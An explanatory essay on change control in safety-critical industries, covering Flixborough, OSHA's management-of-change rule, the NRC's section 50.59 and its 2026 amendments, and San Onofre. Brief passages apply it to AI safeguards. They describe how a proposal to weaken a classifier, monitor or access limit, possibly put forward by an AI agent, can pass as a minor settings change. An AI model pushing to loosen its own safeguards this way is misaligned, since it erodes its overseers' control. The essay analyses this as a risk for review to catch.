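# Change control for safety-critical systems and for AI safeguards

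## What change control is and why safety-critical systems have it

Change control requires a documented review and an authorised decision before anyone modifies a system. Industries adopt it where a failure can kill people. Nuclear power stations, aircraft, spacecraft, submarines, chemical works and medical devices all operate under some version of it, and many organisations apply a lighter version to ordinary software. The chemical industry calls it management of change. Change control is needed because when engineers show that a plant or an aircraft is safe, their analysis covers one particular design, and a later modification can invalidate it without anyone noticing. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem with the measures that limit what their systems do.

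### Flixborough, 1974

On 1 June 1974 an explosion almost completely destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England. It killed 28 people on the site, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged 1,821 nearby houses. The works made the raw material for a type of nylon. One stage of the process ran cyclohexane, a liquid that burns much as petrol does, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and 8.8 kg/cm², nearly nine times atmospheric pressure.

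*The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975) is the official report of the court of inquiry. On the evening of 27 March, staff found cyclohexane leaking from the fifth reactor, and the next morning the plant manager found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting that morning, managers and engineers decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a bypass pipe, and restart. Those present were the general works manager, two plant managers, the engineer for that area of the works, a commissioning engineer from Dutch State Mines (the majority owner) and, for part of the time, the services engineer. The court could not establish who first suggested the bypass, but it found that nobody at the meeting saw the connection as anything other than "a routine plumbing job" and that the emphasis was on restarting production with the least possible delay.

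The two openings were 28 inches across and stood at different heights, and the largest suitable pipe on site was 20 inches across. Fitters welded three lengths of it into a dog-leg and bolted this between two bellows, the flexible steel joints that had sat on either side of the old reactor to absorb expansion. At working pressure the fluid pushed on each bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes. The two thrusts would have cancelled out in a straight pipe, but in the dog-leg they acted along parallel lines some distance apart, so together they tended to turn the pipe. The bellows had to resist this with a sideways force, which bellows are not built to take. That force is Te/L, where T is the thrust, 2e is the gap between the two lines and 2L is the distance between the centres of the bellows. It came to about 2.8 tonnes.

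Nobody at Nypro worked this out. Staff calculated that a 20-inch pipe could carry the flow and that a straight one could hold the pressure, but they made no calculation for the dog-leg or the bellows. They did not consult the relevant British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, which clearly warned, with diagrams, against this kind of arrangement. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. They pressurised the finished assembly to 9 kg/cm², but only to look for leaks. The plant's safety valves opened at 11 kg/cm² (about 10.8 bar), and a test to the British Standard would have gone higher than that. The court thought such a test would almost certainly have broken the assembly and so prevented the disaster. A fifty-year retrospective in The Chemical Engineer (2024) put the likely failure point of the bellows at 10.3 to 10.4 bar, a little under the safety-valve setting.

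A gap in the organisation contributed to these omissions. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, had left early in the year and Nypro had not yet replaced him. The services engineer was covering for him but, in the court's view, was not qualified to do so. The senior managers were chemical engineers. An experienced engineer from the National Coal Board, the other owner, was available to advise, but nobody asked him. He told the court that he would have insisted on finding the cause of the crack and inspecting the other reactors before any restart. The area engineer, the only person at the meeting with serious doubts about restarting, sketched a proper support for the bypass, but nobody built it and he did not press the point. The court found "no overall control or planning" of the work, and no one checked afterwards that it had been done properly.

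The bypass held for two months. It ruptured on 1 June, when the pressure and temperature were somewhat higher than before, though no higher than careful operators could be expected to allow. There is still some doubt about the trigger. *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a short summary by the British safety regulator, HSE, says that a fire on a nearby 8-inch pipe may have come first, a theory the court examined at length and rejected. Both accounts fault the modification. The first failing HSE lists is that Nypro altered the plant without fully assessing the consequences, and the court concluded that a modification had destroyed the integrity of a well-designed plant. The court recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain any modification to the same standards as the original plant.

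### The steps most regimes share

The United States wrote a similar principle into law in 1992, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace regulator, issued *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule for plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. In the explanation published with the rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), OSHA observed that many of the incidents it had reviewed followed a change to the process, and it gave Flixborough as its example. The part of the rule on management of change, 29 CFR 1910.119(l), takes up less than a page. Together with a few neighbouring paragraphs, it contains all the steps that change control regimes tend to share.

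Change control starts from a *baseline*, the approved description of the system and its safety analysis, against which reviewers judge a change. Under the OSHA rule, the baseline is a file of written information covering the chemistry of the process, the materials of the equipment, the piping diagrams, the design of the pressure-relief system, and the safe upper and lower limits for temperature and pressure.

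The next step is *screening*, which determines whether a change needs a full evaluation. The OSHA rule covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures, as well as changes to facilities that affect a covered process. It exempts only a "replacement in kind".

A change that does not qualify for the exemption goes to *evaluation*, a written assessment against fixed criteria. Under OSHA's rule, before any change the employer must address its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, the operating procedures it alters, the time it needs and the authorisation it requires. The rule does not limit how much risk a change may add. The US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.59, is stricter because its criteria determine when a plant must go to its regulator before making a change.

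The *approval authority* is the person or body that must consent to a change. OSHA lets the employer choose who this is and does not itself approve changes in advance. Paragraph (l) does not require the person who authorises a change to be different from the person who proposed it.

*Verification* takes place after the work and before the system runs again. It checks that what the workers built matches what the authority approved. The OSHA rule calls this a pre-startup safety review and requires it when a modification to the plant is large enough to alter the baseline file. The last step is the *record*. The employer must update the baseline and the operating procedures so that the next person to propose a change has a current description of the plant.

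The American standard ANSI/ISA-84, quoted in the engineering textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems*, covers the automatic systems that shut a plant down when something goes wrong. It requires procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve changes to those systems. Like the OSHA rule, it exempts like-for-like replacements.

### Why classification is the first point of dispute

Change control has to exempt some replacements, because no plant could run if every new gasket needed a hazard study. OSHA's draft used the phrase "replacement in kind" without defining it, and companies asked what it meant. Exxon pointed out that it could hardly mean the same brand and model number, and proposed a definition. OSHA adopted it almost word for word, defining a replacement in kind as one "which satisfies the design specification".

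Under this definition, whether a replacement counts as a change depends on the specification. Suppose a maintenance crew replaces a steel valve with a brass one of the same size and pressure rating. If the specification requires steel, this is a change and needs review. If it lists only the size and rating, the crew can argue that the new valve satisfies it. OSHA's advice to employers, *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*, gives the switch from steel to brass as an example of a subtle change whose effect on operating procedures needs evaluation. A less detailed specification therefore exempts more replacements from review, and the maintenance worker is often the first to interpret it.

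In an interpretation letter, OSHA (1996) explained that even a modification too slight to need a pre-startup review falls under management of change unless it is a replacement in kind. Anyone who wants to avoid the procedure lawfully therefore has a strong reason to argue that a change qualifies as one. Someone also has to decide whether a change that goes through the procedure is minor or complex. OSHA's guidance suggests that a checklist and one authorised reviewer may be enough for a minor, well-understood change, while a complex one may call for a hazard evaluation and approval by the operations, maintenance and safety departments.

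What counts as a change has been an open question since 1992. In comments on the draft, Air Products and Chemicals asked OSHA to include changes of procedure, while Amoco and the American Iron and Steel Institute asked it to exclude building work with no bearing on the process. OSHA agreed to both requests. The CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, later found that some companies applied their change reviews only to physical alterations. In an incident at Equilon, staff assumed that a drum of hot material had cooled to a safe temperature in the two days after a power failure. A heat-transfer calculation would have shown that cooling needed weeks. Nobody had altered any equipment, so a rule requiring review only of physical alterations would not have triggered one.

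Staffing is the most contested case. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, a 2009 OSHA memorandum described when personnel changes need a change review, though the firm doubts that one in ten safety and personnel managers has read it. CSB's *Three Catastrophic Hydrogen Fluoride Incidents at Honeywell Geismar* (2025) lists the management of organisational and personnel change among the safety issues behind a 2023 explosion in Louisiana. Safety+Health's *Safety board urges chemical industry to follow through on corrective actions* reported that the board has recommended that OSHA add such changes to the rule. Flixborough is a fair argument for the proposal, because the works engineer's departure left the equipment unchanged but removed the person most likely to have stopped the bypass.

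### How an advocate can succeed

Reviewers should judge a change by evidence and criteria, but the person proposing it usually knows more about it than they do, writes most of the paperwork, and wants it approved. The typical change form in OSHA's guidance, for example, has entries for the change's purpose, technical basis and safety considerations, which the proposer is best placed to fill in.

An *internal advocate* is someone inside the organisation, human or AI, who argues for a change and either gains from its approval or is set on it. The term does not imply bad faith. The Department of Employment's court cleared everyone at Nypro of knowingly running a risk, but had no doubt that the wish to resume production led them to overlook the danger. Change control needs steps that hold when such a person argues well, and whether they hold depends on how the argument succeeds. An advocate can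 succeed by giving good reasons, by giving misleading reasons, or by getting the change classed as one that needs no review.

A review should accept good arguments even from interested parties, because excluding those parties would mean losing their good arguments too. OSHA's draft rule would have made employers correct any deficient equipment "before further use". Amoco, which had an obvious commercial interest in running without interruption, objected that this would force needless shutdowns, and that shutting down and restarting a refinery are themselves dangerous. OSHA found the argument convincing and allowed employers to delay the correction if they take the steps needed to keep operation safe meanwhile. Amoco was arguing from outside the regulator, but a review should let interested parties do as it did and put their reasons on a public record, where OSHA and the unions could test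 Amoco's.

Reasons can be true and still mislead a reviewer. Nypro's staff had two sound calculations, one for flow and one for pressure in a straight pipe. If they had attached both to a change form, a busy reviewer might well have signed it because the figures looked relevant. Neither calculation covered the sideways force on the bellows, which was what mattered, and a reviewer would have had to know enough to ask about it. Experiments on persuasion offer some evidence of how far a skilled arguer can get reviewers to overlook such gaps.

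At Flixborough, the bypass was treated as "routine plumbing", so no evaluation took place. It would not have qualified as a replacement in kind under OSHA's later definition, since a bent pipe does not satisfy the specification for a reactor. But a definition helps only if somebody applies it, and the people in a position to do so were the ones who wanted to restart the plant. Calling a change "temporary" can also lead people to skip the review. Hansard (1975) records that the minister who presented the inquiry's findings to Parliament described the pipe as temporarily installed. OSHA warns in its guidance that temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent unless someone sets a time limit and monitors it. Its rule requires the same review for temporary changes as for any other.

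These routes need different defences. Better-qualified reviewers and more precise criteria help against misleading reasons, but not against changes that never reach a reviewer. Tighter screening catches more of those changes, but it also sends more trivial ones through the full procedure, which gives busy people a motive to bypass it.

Personal authority is a weak substitute for these controls. In its draft rule, OSHA proposed to waive the written permit for welding and similar work whenever the person responsible for authorising the work was present. Several companies objected in their comments, including Mars, which argued that this person's presence does not ensure that anyone follows the steps. OSHA dropped the waiver.

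### What counts as an AI safeguard

An *AI safeguard* is a measure that limits or monitors what an AI system does. One example is a classifier, a separate program that reads the messages to and from a chatbot and blocks harmful ones, such as requests for instructions for making a nerve agent. Another is a monitor that reads the log of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) and alerts a person when the agent does something it should not. A third is an access restriction, such as a setting that keeps an agent off the open internet.

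People who want to loosen these measures will rarely describe the change as removing a safeguard. They will propose that the classifier block a little less readily because it is turning away chemistry students, or that the monitor read one log in ten because reading them all is expensive. They may ask to add one more website to the list the agent can reach. If a developer uses AI agents to write its code, the proposal may come from an agent. Each request can be reasonable, and each can also pass for a settings adjustment. In a chemical plant, that description would not exempt a change from review, because OSHA counts revisions to computer programs and changes to alarms and interlocks among the equipment changes that need it.

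The exemption for replacements in kind is harder to apply to AI safeguards. A newer classifier counts as a replacement in kind only if it meets a written specification, which might state the share of harmful requests the classifier must catch and the tests that measure it. Without a specification, whoever proposes the replacement decides whether it is exempt.

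## The US nuclear rule on plant modifications, 10 CFR 50.59

Section 50.59 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets the company that runs a US nuclear plant (the licensee) decide whether a modification needs permission from the regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule separates changes the licensee can make on its own authority from those that need a *licence amendment*, a change to the licence that the NRC must approve in advance. The baseline for these decisions is the plant's *safety analysis report*, which describes the design and the analyses that show it to be safe. The NRC grants the plant's licence on the strength of this report.

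A licensee has good reason to care whether a change needs a license amendment. Opponents can contest an amendment in a hearing, and National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that under procedures the NRC published in November 2026, such a case will usually follow a 12-month schedule. A change made under section 50.59 requires no application and no opportunity for a hearing. Licensees have also withdrawn some beneficial changes once they found that these would need an amendment, according to *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000). This is the final draft of the revised edition of NEI 96-07, a handbook for applying the rule by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body.

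### From proposal to record

The rule, eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, defines a change as a modification, addition or removal that affects a design function, the method of performing or controlling that function, or an evaluation showing that the plant will perform it. A design function is, roughly, a job that the safety analysis relies on the equipment to do. Because the definition includes evaluations, a licensee that alters a calculation in the safety analysis report has made a change even if nobody touches the plant. The rule also covers tests and experiments that the report does not describe, such as running equipment outside the bounds of its design.

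The licensee's staff first check whether section 50.59 applies to the proposed change. Changes to security and emergency plans have their own procedures, as do changes to fire protection at many plants. Maintenance, including related temporary alterations, falls under a separate maintenance rule and, according to NEI, needs no screening under section 50.59. If the proposal would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence, the licensee must apply for a licence amendment, whatever the answers to the other questions in the review.

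Staff next screen the proposal by asking whether it meets the definition of a change. If it affects no design function, they can go ahead without a full evaluation. The definition therefore determines which proposals need one, and the industry argued hard over its wording. The NRC's 1998 draft defined a change as any modification to, addition to or removal from the plant as described in the safety analysis report. *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the NRC notice announcing the current rule, records that most comments on this definition asked for a way to screen out changes with no effect on design functions, because otherwise even a trivial addition could need an evaluation. The final definition allows this. Companies subject to the rule thus helped shape its wording, much as Exxon had done with OSHA's "replacement in kind" exemption.

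A proposal that survives screening goes to evaluation against eight criteria. The licensee needs an amendment if the change would do any one of these things:

1. make an accident in the safety analysis report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
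4. make the consequences of an equipment malfunction in the report more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction whose result the report does not cover;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, namely the metal cladding around the fuel, the reactor's cooling circuit and the containment;
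8. depart from a method of calculation that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

If the answer to all eight questions is no, the licensee writes down its reasons and makes the change. It must keep records of plant changes until the licence ends and records of procedure changes for five years. At least once every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report that briefly describes each change and summarises its evaluation. NRC inspectors can examine the full evaluations at the plant, but they usually do so after the change is in service.

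NEI tells licensees to first establish that a change is safe through ordinary engineering review, and to use section 50.59 only to decide whether the NRC must also review it. A safe change may therefore still need an amendment, and if no amendment is needed, the change rests on the licensee's own judgement that it is safe.

### How much the criteria leave to judgement

The rule does not define "minimal", so in practice the definition comes from the handbook. According to NRC staff guidance, the agency endorsed the November 2000 edition as a way of complying with the rule, and most licensees use guidance based on it. The figures below come from the final draft, dated February 2000.

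Engineers usually judge whether a change makes a malfunction more likely qualitatively or from what other plants have done. If they calculate the likelihood, the change needs an amendment when the figure more than doubles. Some changes need an amendment whatever the figure, including any that reduces the redundancy or independence of safety equipment or pushes stresses past the limits in engineering codes. A licensee may replace an automatic safety action with a manual one without asking the NRC if it shows that operators can act in time under the expected conditions, includes the action in their procedures and training, and considers how they would recover from a mistake.

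The handbook resolves uncertainty in favour of the change. It treats an effect on likelihood as negligible if the effect is so small, or the uncertainty so large, that an engineer cannot reasonably conclude that the likelihood has risen. It applies the same reasoning to radiation doses. Some allowance like this is necessary, since nobody can prove that a new valve adds no risk at all. But it can give advocates of a change an advantage if their analysis is vague, because a precise one might reveal an increase.

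The handbook also narrows what counts as new. An accident is of a different type only if it is about as likely as those already in the safety analysis report. A new pump might fail for a reason the old one could not, but if the report already covers the pump's failure to run, the result is the same and the change passes. An upgrade from analogue to digital control of the water supply also passes if the report covers each possible end result, such as the flow jumping to its maximum. These tests depend on the evaluator thinking of the possible failures. At Flixborough nobody thought of the sideways force on the bellows, and an evaluator who also missed it would in good faith answer no to the question about new malfunctions.

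### Ten per cent of what is left

For accidents, "consequences" means radiation dose to the public or to operators in the control room. Under the handbook, an increase is minimal if it is no more than 10 per cent of the gap between the licensee's current calculated dose and the regulatory limit. A second condition, a cap from the NRC's review guidelines, is discussed below. NEI (2011) keeps the 10 per cent test in a draft appendix to the handbook.

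For example, a licensee might calculate that an accident would produce a dose of 10 rem (a unit of radiation dose) at the boundary of the plant's exclusion area, where the limit is 25 rem. The gap is 15 rem, so a change may add up to 1.5 rem without NRC approval. In one of NEI's examples, a change to the ventilation would raise the dose to control room operators from 4 rem to 4.5 rem, against a limit of 5 rem. The gap is 1 rem and the allowance is 0.1 rem, so the change needs NRC approval even though the dose would stay under the limit.

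The allowance applies to each change separately, and the baseline is updated after each one. Under paragraph (c)(3), the safety analysis report includes the effects of changes the licensee has evaluated since its last update to the NRC. If a first change adds 1.5 rem, the calculated dose rises to 11.5 rem and the gap to the limit shrinks to 13.5 rem, so the next change may add up to 1.35 rem. Each change that uses its full allowance leaves nine tenths of the gap, so after *n* such changes the gap is 15 × 0.9ⁿ rem.

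| Maximal changes | Calculated dose (rem) | Gap to the limit (rem) | Share of original gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 11.5 | 13.5 | 90% |
| 5 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 59% |
| 10 | 19.8 | 5.2 | 35% |

The dose never reaches the limit, but ten changes nearly double it, and this test alone would not have required prior NRC approval for any of them.

A moving baseline also gives licensees a reason to divide a large change into small ones. In another of NEI's examples, the calculated thyroid dose from a fuel-handling accident is 25 rem and the limit is 300. A proposed change would add 40 rem, which exceeds the allowance of 27.5, so the licensee needs an amendment. Two changes of 20 rem each, made in succession, would both pass the test and reach the same total of 65 rem. A licensee could do this only if the two steps counted as separate changes. Companies commenting on the 1999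 rule wanted to evaluate changes together if they depended on one another or belonged to a single project. Grouping would prevent this kind of splitting, but it could also let a licensee offset a loss in one place with an improvement in another.

The cap often stops the increases much sooner than the 10 per cent test would. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan*, its staff's manual for reviewing applications, sets lower dose guidelines for certain accidents that are more likely than the worst ones. To count as minimal, an increase must also keep the new dose within the guideline for that accident. For the fuel-handling accident, the guideline is 75 rem to the thyroid. A plant that starts at 50 rem may add 25 rem, which is exactly 10 per cent of its gap of 250 rem, but may add no more after that. Without the cap, ten changes could raise the dose to about 213 rem. For a steam generator tube rupture,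 the guideline is 30 rem, so a plant at 25 rem may add 5 rem, where the 10 per cent test alone would allow 27.5. According to the handbook, the most severe accidents have no such lower guideline, so their doses can keep rising as the table shows.

Some older plants already exceed a guideline, and for them the handbook defines a minimal increase as 0.1 rem. Read literally, this gives no allowance to a plant at exactly 75 rem in the fuel-handling case, but lets a plant at 77 rem add 0.1 rem with each change, measured from the dose after the previous change.

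The limits on the cladding, cooling circuit and containment have no "minimal" tolerance, so a change that would cause one to be exceeded or altered needs an amendment, however small the effect. Another criterion covers methods of calculation. The dose in all these tests is the licensee's own figure, not one independently checked by the NRC, so a licensee free to choose a more favourable method could make more changes allowable without altering the plant. Under the current rule, a licensee may change an element of a method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, and may switch to a different method only if the NRC has approved it for the purpose.

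### From "unreviewed safety question" to the 1999 rule

The NRC's predecessor created section 50.59 in 1962 and revised its criteria in 1968. For the next three decades, a licensee had to ask whether its change involved an "unreviewed safety question". A change did if the probability or consequences of an accident or malfunction "may be increased", if a new type of accident or malfunction might become possible, or if the change reduced a margin of safety that supported the technical specifications.

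The phrase "may be increased" sets no lower limit, so a literal reading would require companies to refer a change to the regulator for any conceivable increase. Few companies read it that way. In 1989 the industry issued a guide, NSAC-125, and many licensees based their procedures on it. NRC staff (1997) thought the guide's process was generally sound but could not endorse it, partly because its advice on increases in probability and consequences did not match the wording of the rule. The staff and the licensees had interpreted the same sentences differently for years, which the staff attributed to unclear wording.

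According to NEI's foreword, the differences came into clear focus in 1996. The foreword does not name Millstone, a nuclear station in Connecticut, but the trouble there had become national news early that year. George Galatis, an engineer with the company that ran the station, had objected to how crews refuelled Unit 1. They routinely moved the whole reactor core into the spent fuel pool, while the plant's safety analysis treated removing about a third of the core as the normal case. A full core gives off more heat, which the pool's cooling system has to remove. Galatis made little progress inside the company and took the matter to the NRC in 1995.

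At Millstone, practice had drifted from the baseline, and a screening step catches only changes that somebody proposes. When the NRC later rewrote the rule, one commenter wanted it to apply only to "proposed" changes and not to "de facto" ones. That distinction would have put a case like Millstone's outside change control.

The NRC reviewed the lessons of these events in 1997, and in March 1998 the Commission (the agency's governing members) told its staff to draft a new rule. According to the staff's summary of the instruction (NRC, 1999), the rule was to allow "minimal" increases in probability or consequences, with minimal meaning more than negligible. The NRC published a proposal that October and received comments from 60 organisations and individuals, including 35 utilities with power reactors and six private individuals. Forty of the 60 endorsed NEI's submission. A few saw no need for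 a new rule and wanted the NRC to endorse the industry handbook instead.

The NRC's final rule, issued in October 1999, dropped the term "unreviewed safety question". According to the NRC, the term had confused whether a change is safe with whether the NRC needs to review it. An engineer who had to declare a "safety question" to request a review might well hesitate, so a neutral test should make it easier to answer honestly. The rule also split the old compound tests into separate criteria and replaced the margin-of-safety test with criteria on barriers and methods of calculation. It was stricter than the old rule in stating that changes to analyses count, but looser in allowing small increases.

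The industry also asked to install and test modifications while the NRC was still considering whether to allow their use, since a complex one can take months or years to build. The Commission agreed, provided that the installation and testing do not themselves need approval. The licensee bears the risk that the NRC will refuse. This makes sense as engineering, but it puts some pressure on the NRC to approve equipment that a company has already paid for and installed. The owner of the San Onofre plant in California went further and put new steam generators into service without seeking a license amendment for the replacement as a whole.

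### The July 2026 proposal

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two amendments to section 50.59 as part of a much larger package. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* says the full document is 553 pages long. The package follows a May 2025 executive order in which President Trump directed the agency to revise its regulations wholesale.

The first amendment would let a licensee satisfy the criteria on accident frequency and malfunction likelihood with a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that estimates how often each combination of failures would lead to a serious accident. Its main outputs are the core damage frequency and the large early release frequency, which measures how often a large amount of radioactive material would escape before people nearby could be protected. A letter from the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Proposed Rulemaking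 on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), gives the numerical limits. A change would have to raise core damage frequency by less than 5 in 10 million per reactor-year and large early release frequency by less than 5 in 100 million. The plant's total risk would have to stay below 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for large early releases.

The licensee would also have to maintain safety margins and *defence in depth*, the principle that a plant should have several independent layers of protection so that no single failure can cause harm. Its risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC would need to have accepted the model in an earlier application. The other six criteria would stay, and a licensee could keep using the present approach for these two.

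A limit on total risk improves on the dose test in one respect, because it explicitly caps how much risk many small changes can add up to. However, the allowance for each change does not shrink as the plant approaches the limit. A plant with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 could make about a hundred changes of the maximum allowed size before reaching the limit. Each decision at that plant would also depend on a 1 per cent difference in a modelled figure. Errors that affect the model equally before and after the change will partly cancel out, but a failure that the model omits will appear in neither figure.

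NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* gives the agency's reasons. In 1999 the Commission did not let licensees use such models under section 50.59 but foresaw that it might later allow them, and the models have since matured. The NRC already relies on them in its rules on maintenance and fire protection and in its oversight of operating reactors. They can reveal weaknesses that a traditional analysis of fixed accident scenarios would miss. The NRC also expects their use to make decisions more consistent, which is plausible because the present test for malfunctions depends heavily on qualitative judgement.

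The second amendment would relax the criterion on methods of calculation. The NRC now reviews most new methods one at a time. Under the proposal, a licensee could set up a programme to verify that its software solves the equations correctly, validate the results against evidence and quantify the remaining uncertainty. Once the NRC had approved that programme for a particular method, the licensee could change the method without further approval if the new version met the programme's criteria. The NRC cites similar approaches in aviation and at the Food and Drug Administration, which also approves in advance plans for some future changes to AI medical devices.

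The argument for this is that the present rule can keep plants on obsolete analytical tools. Computing power and data have improved greatly since many licensees wrote their safety analyses, but a licensee may have to apply for an amendment to use a more accurate method. The NRC calls this an unnecessary burden that discourages better analysis. The agency also has in mind new kinds of reactor with little operating history, whose owners will want to revise their models as data come in without seeking NRC approval each time.

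Suppose that a plant's calculated dose in the fuel-handling accident is 75 rem, which is the guideline limit, and a new method puts the same accident at 60. The plant is no safer than before, but its licensee now has 15 rem of room for modifications that raise the dose. The licensee should be free to use that room if the old method was needlessly pessimistic, since the room was always there, but if the new method is optimistic, using it reduces a real safety margin. The NRC's staff were wary of this in 1997, when they held that a licensee could not base a decision under section 50.59 on a comparison of results from two different methods and had to analyse the plant before and after the change with the same valid method. The new proposal relies on a sound process to reject an optimistic method even when the people running the process would benefit from it.

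A regulatory guide that took effect in June 2026 already accepts another NEI method as an alternative to the section 50.59 criteria, according to PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide*.

The July proposal does not appear to be final. Power Magazine reported that the NRC's chairman was aiming to finish it around the end of 2026 or early 2027. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported that in October the agency finished a different rule, on reusing data from government reactor projects, and called it the first major change to its reactor regulations under the executive order.

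### Who would check the self-approvals

The advisory committee, a body of outside experts that Congress established in 1957, supported the package "at a high level". It considered using risk figures in section 50.59 consistent with decades of NRC practice. It acknowledged doubts about the models' quality and uncertainties, and about the effect of updating them after the NRC has accepted a version, but thought long experience of peer review at operating plants showed these issues were manageable.

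ACRS's main reservation was about safety margins and defence in depth, the parts of the test without numerical limits. The draft guidance is detailed on risk models and frequency limits, but on these two ACRS found little more than an instruction to document and justify how the licensee has maintained them. Deciding whether a plant still has enough of either takes considerable qualitative judgement. When a licensee applies for a risk-based amendment today, NRC staff check that judgement before the change goes ahead. Under the proposal, the licensee would make it alone, in what the committee called "self-approvals". The committee recommended that early audits or inspections concentrate on these assessments and that the staff revise the guidance based on what they find.

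An internal advocate would find this part of the test the easiest to argue. A colleague can rerun a risk calculation and get a different number, but a fluent written argument that defence in depth remains adequate is much harder to refute, particularly if the calculated increase in risk is tiny and the guidance offers no criteria for rejecting the argument.

The NRC would therefore have to rely more on inspecting changes afterwards, and its capacity to do so is in doubt. FedScoop reported unusually high attrition at the agency and a White House budget plan to cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the NRC had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". Judging whether a licensee has argued its way past a safety margin requires that kind of experience. Senators at the hearing raised the possibility of skipped steps.

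Critics of the October rule on government data, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that it could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that it would still review every application itself. It cannot give that answer for the amendments to section 50.59, which are meant to let more changes proceed without an application. The better defence is that reviewing trivial changes takes up the NRC's limited attention. This argument has merit, and the withdrawn improvements that NEI described support it. But it assumes that licensees will correctly distinguish trivial changes from serious ones, and the NRC would check those judgements in advance less often. The advisory committee also warned that the breadth and speed of the whole package could produce contradictions between its parts, and urged the staff to look for them before making it final.

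The committee may soon have less to do. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that limits the committee to reviews the agency considers legally required and focuses it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The rule removes the provision for referring operating-licence amendments to the committee and the requirement to refer licence-renewal applications. The Commission could still ask for a particular review. The committee would also lose its authority to recommend a new rule and receive a response within 90 days. It might have wanted to use that authority if the self-approvals turned out badly. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, who signed the July letter, said that the rule reflects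 the committee's mission.

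## New steam generators without a licence amendment at San Onofre

San Onofre is a closed nuclear station on the coast of southern California. Units 2 and 3 began commercial operation in 1983 and 1984, each with two steam generators. These are heat exchangers about 65 feet tall. Hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin U-shaped tubes and boils a separate supply of water around them. The tube walls keep the radioactive water apart from the steam that drives the turbine.

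The tubes in the original steam generators were deteriorating, and in 2004 the owner, Southern California Edison, hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four replacement generators. Edison expected the project to cost about $680 million. In June 2006 it told the NRC that it would replace the generators under section 50.59, without applying for a licence amendment for the new design. This was normal practice, as 53 of the 65 US plants with steam generators had replaced theirs this way since 1989, and six had done so after an amendment. Contractors finished installing the new generators in Unit 2 in April 2010 and in Unit 3 in February 2011.

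On 31 January 2012 operators detected a leak of about 82 gallons a day in one of Unit 3's steam generators and shut the reactor down. The leak did little harm, and the operators followed their procedures. But eight tubes later failed pressure tests, which meant they might have burst in some accidents. Inspectors also found unexpected wear in Unit 2, which was already shut for refuelling. Neither reactor ran again, and Edison announced their permanent closure in June 2013. It had concluded that further repairs and a restart would cost too much, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Issues Notice of Violation for San Onofre*.

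### Why the new tubes wore out

The most detailed account of the design is Mitsubishi's root-cause report, which the NRC (2013) published with commercially sensitive passages removed. Mitsubishi made the new tubes from an alloy that resists corrosion better than the old one but conducts heat about 10 per cent less well. To deliver the same heat from the same space, each generator needed 11 per cent more tube surface. The number of tubes rose from 9,350 to 9,727. Mitsubishi also removed a cylinder that had supported the plate holding the tube ends. It changed the supports for the U-bends at the top, using flat anti-vibration bars that ran between the columns of tubes and supported them at up to 12 points around the bend.

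The mixture flowing past the U-bends in the new generators contained an unusual amount of steam. A calculation made after the leak put the peak *void fraction*, the share of the volume that is steam, at 99.6 per cent, the highest of any comparable Mitsubishi design. Liquid water damps vibration, so tubes surrounded by nearly pure steam shake more easily. The mixture also flows faster where there is more steam.

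These conditions allowed *fluid-elastic instability*. When one tube in a bundle moves slightly, it changes the flow around its neighbours, which pushes them too. At low flow speeds, damping absorbs the energy. Above a critical speed, the flow supplies energy faster than damping removes it, and the vibration grows abruptly.

A U-shaped tube can shake sideways, towards the bars on either side of it, or within the plane of the U, sliding along the bars. The bars block sideways movement, but only friction resists sliding. Designers worried about sideways shaking because a curved tube is stiffer in its own plane, and a Japanese engineering guideline advised that a design that controlled sideways instability did not need to consider in-plane instability. Edison and Mitsubishi therefore aimed for almost no gap between tubes and bars, while avoiding heavy contact that might dent the tubes. This design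 held the tubes well against sideways movement but left very little friction to stop them sliding.

Comparing the two units supports this explanation. Mitsubishi had manufactured more uniform parts for Unit 3, and it estimated that this halved the force between tubes and bars. About 160 tubes wore against one another in each Unit 3 generator, compared with two tubes in Unit 2, which had run for twice as long. Mitsubishi had a commercial interest in how the failure was explained, but World Nuclear News' *Vendor singled out by SONGS findings* reported that the NRC's special inspection team also found that manufacturing changes had reduced the contact force.

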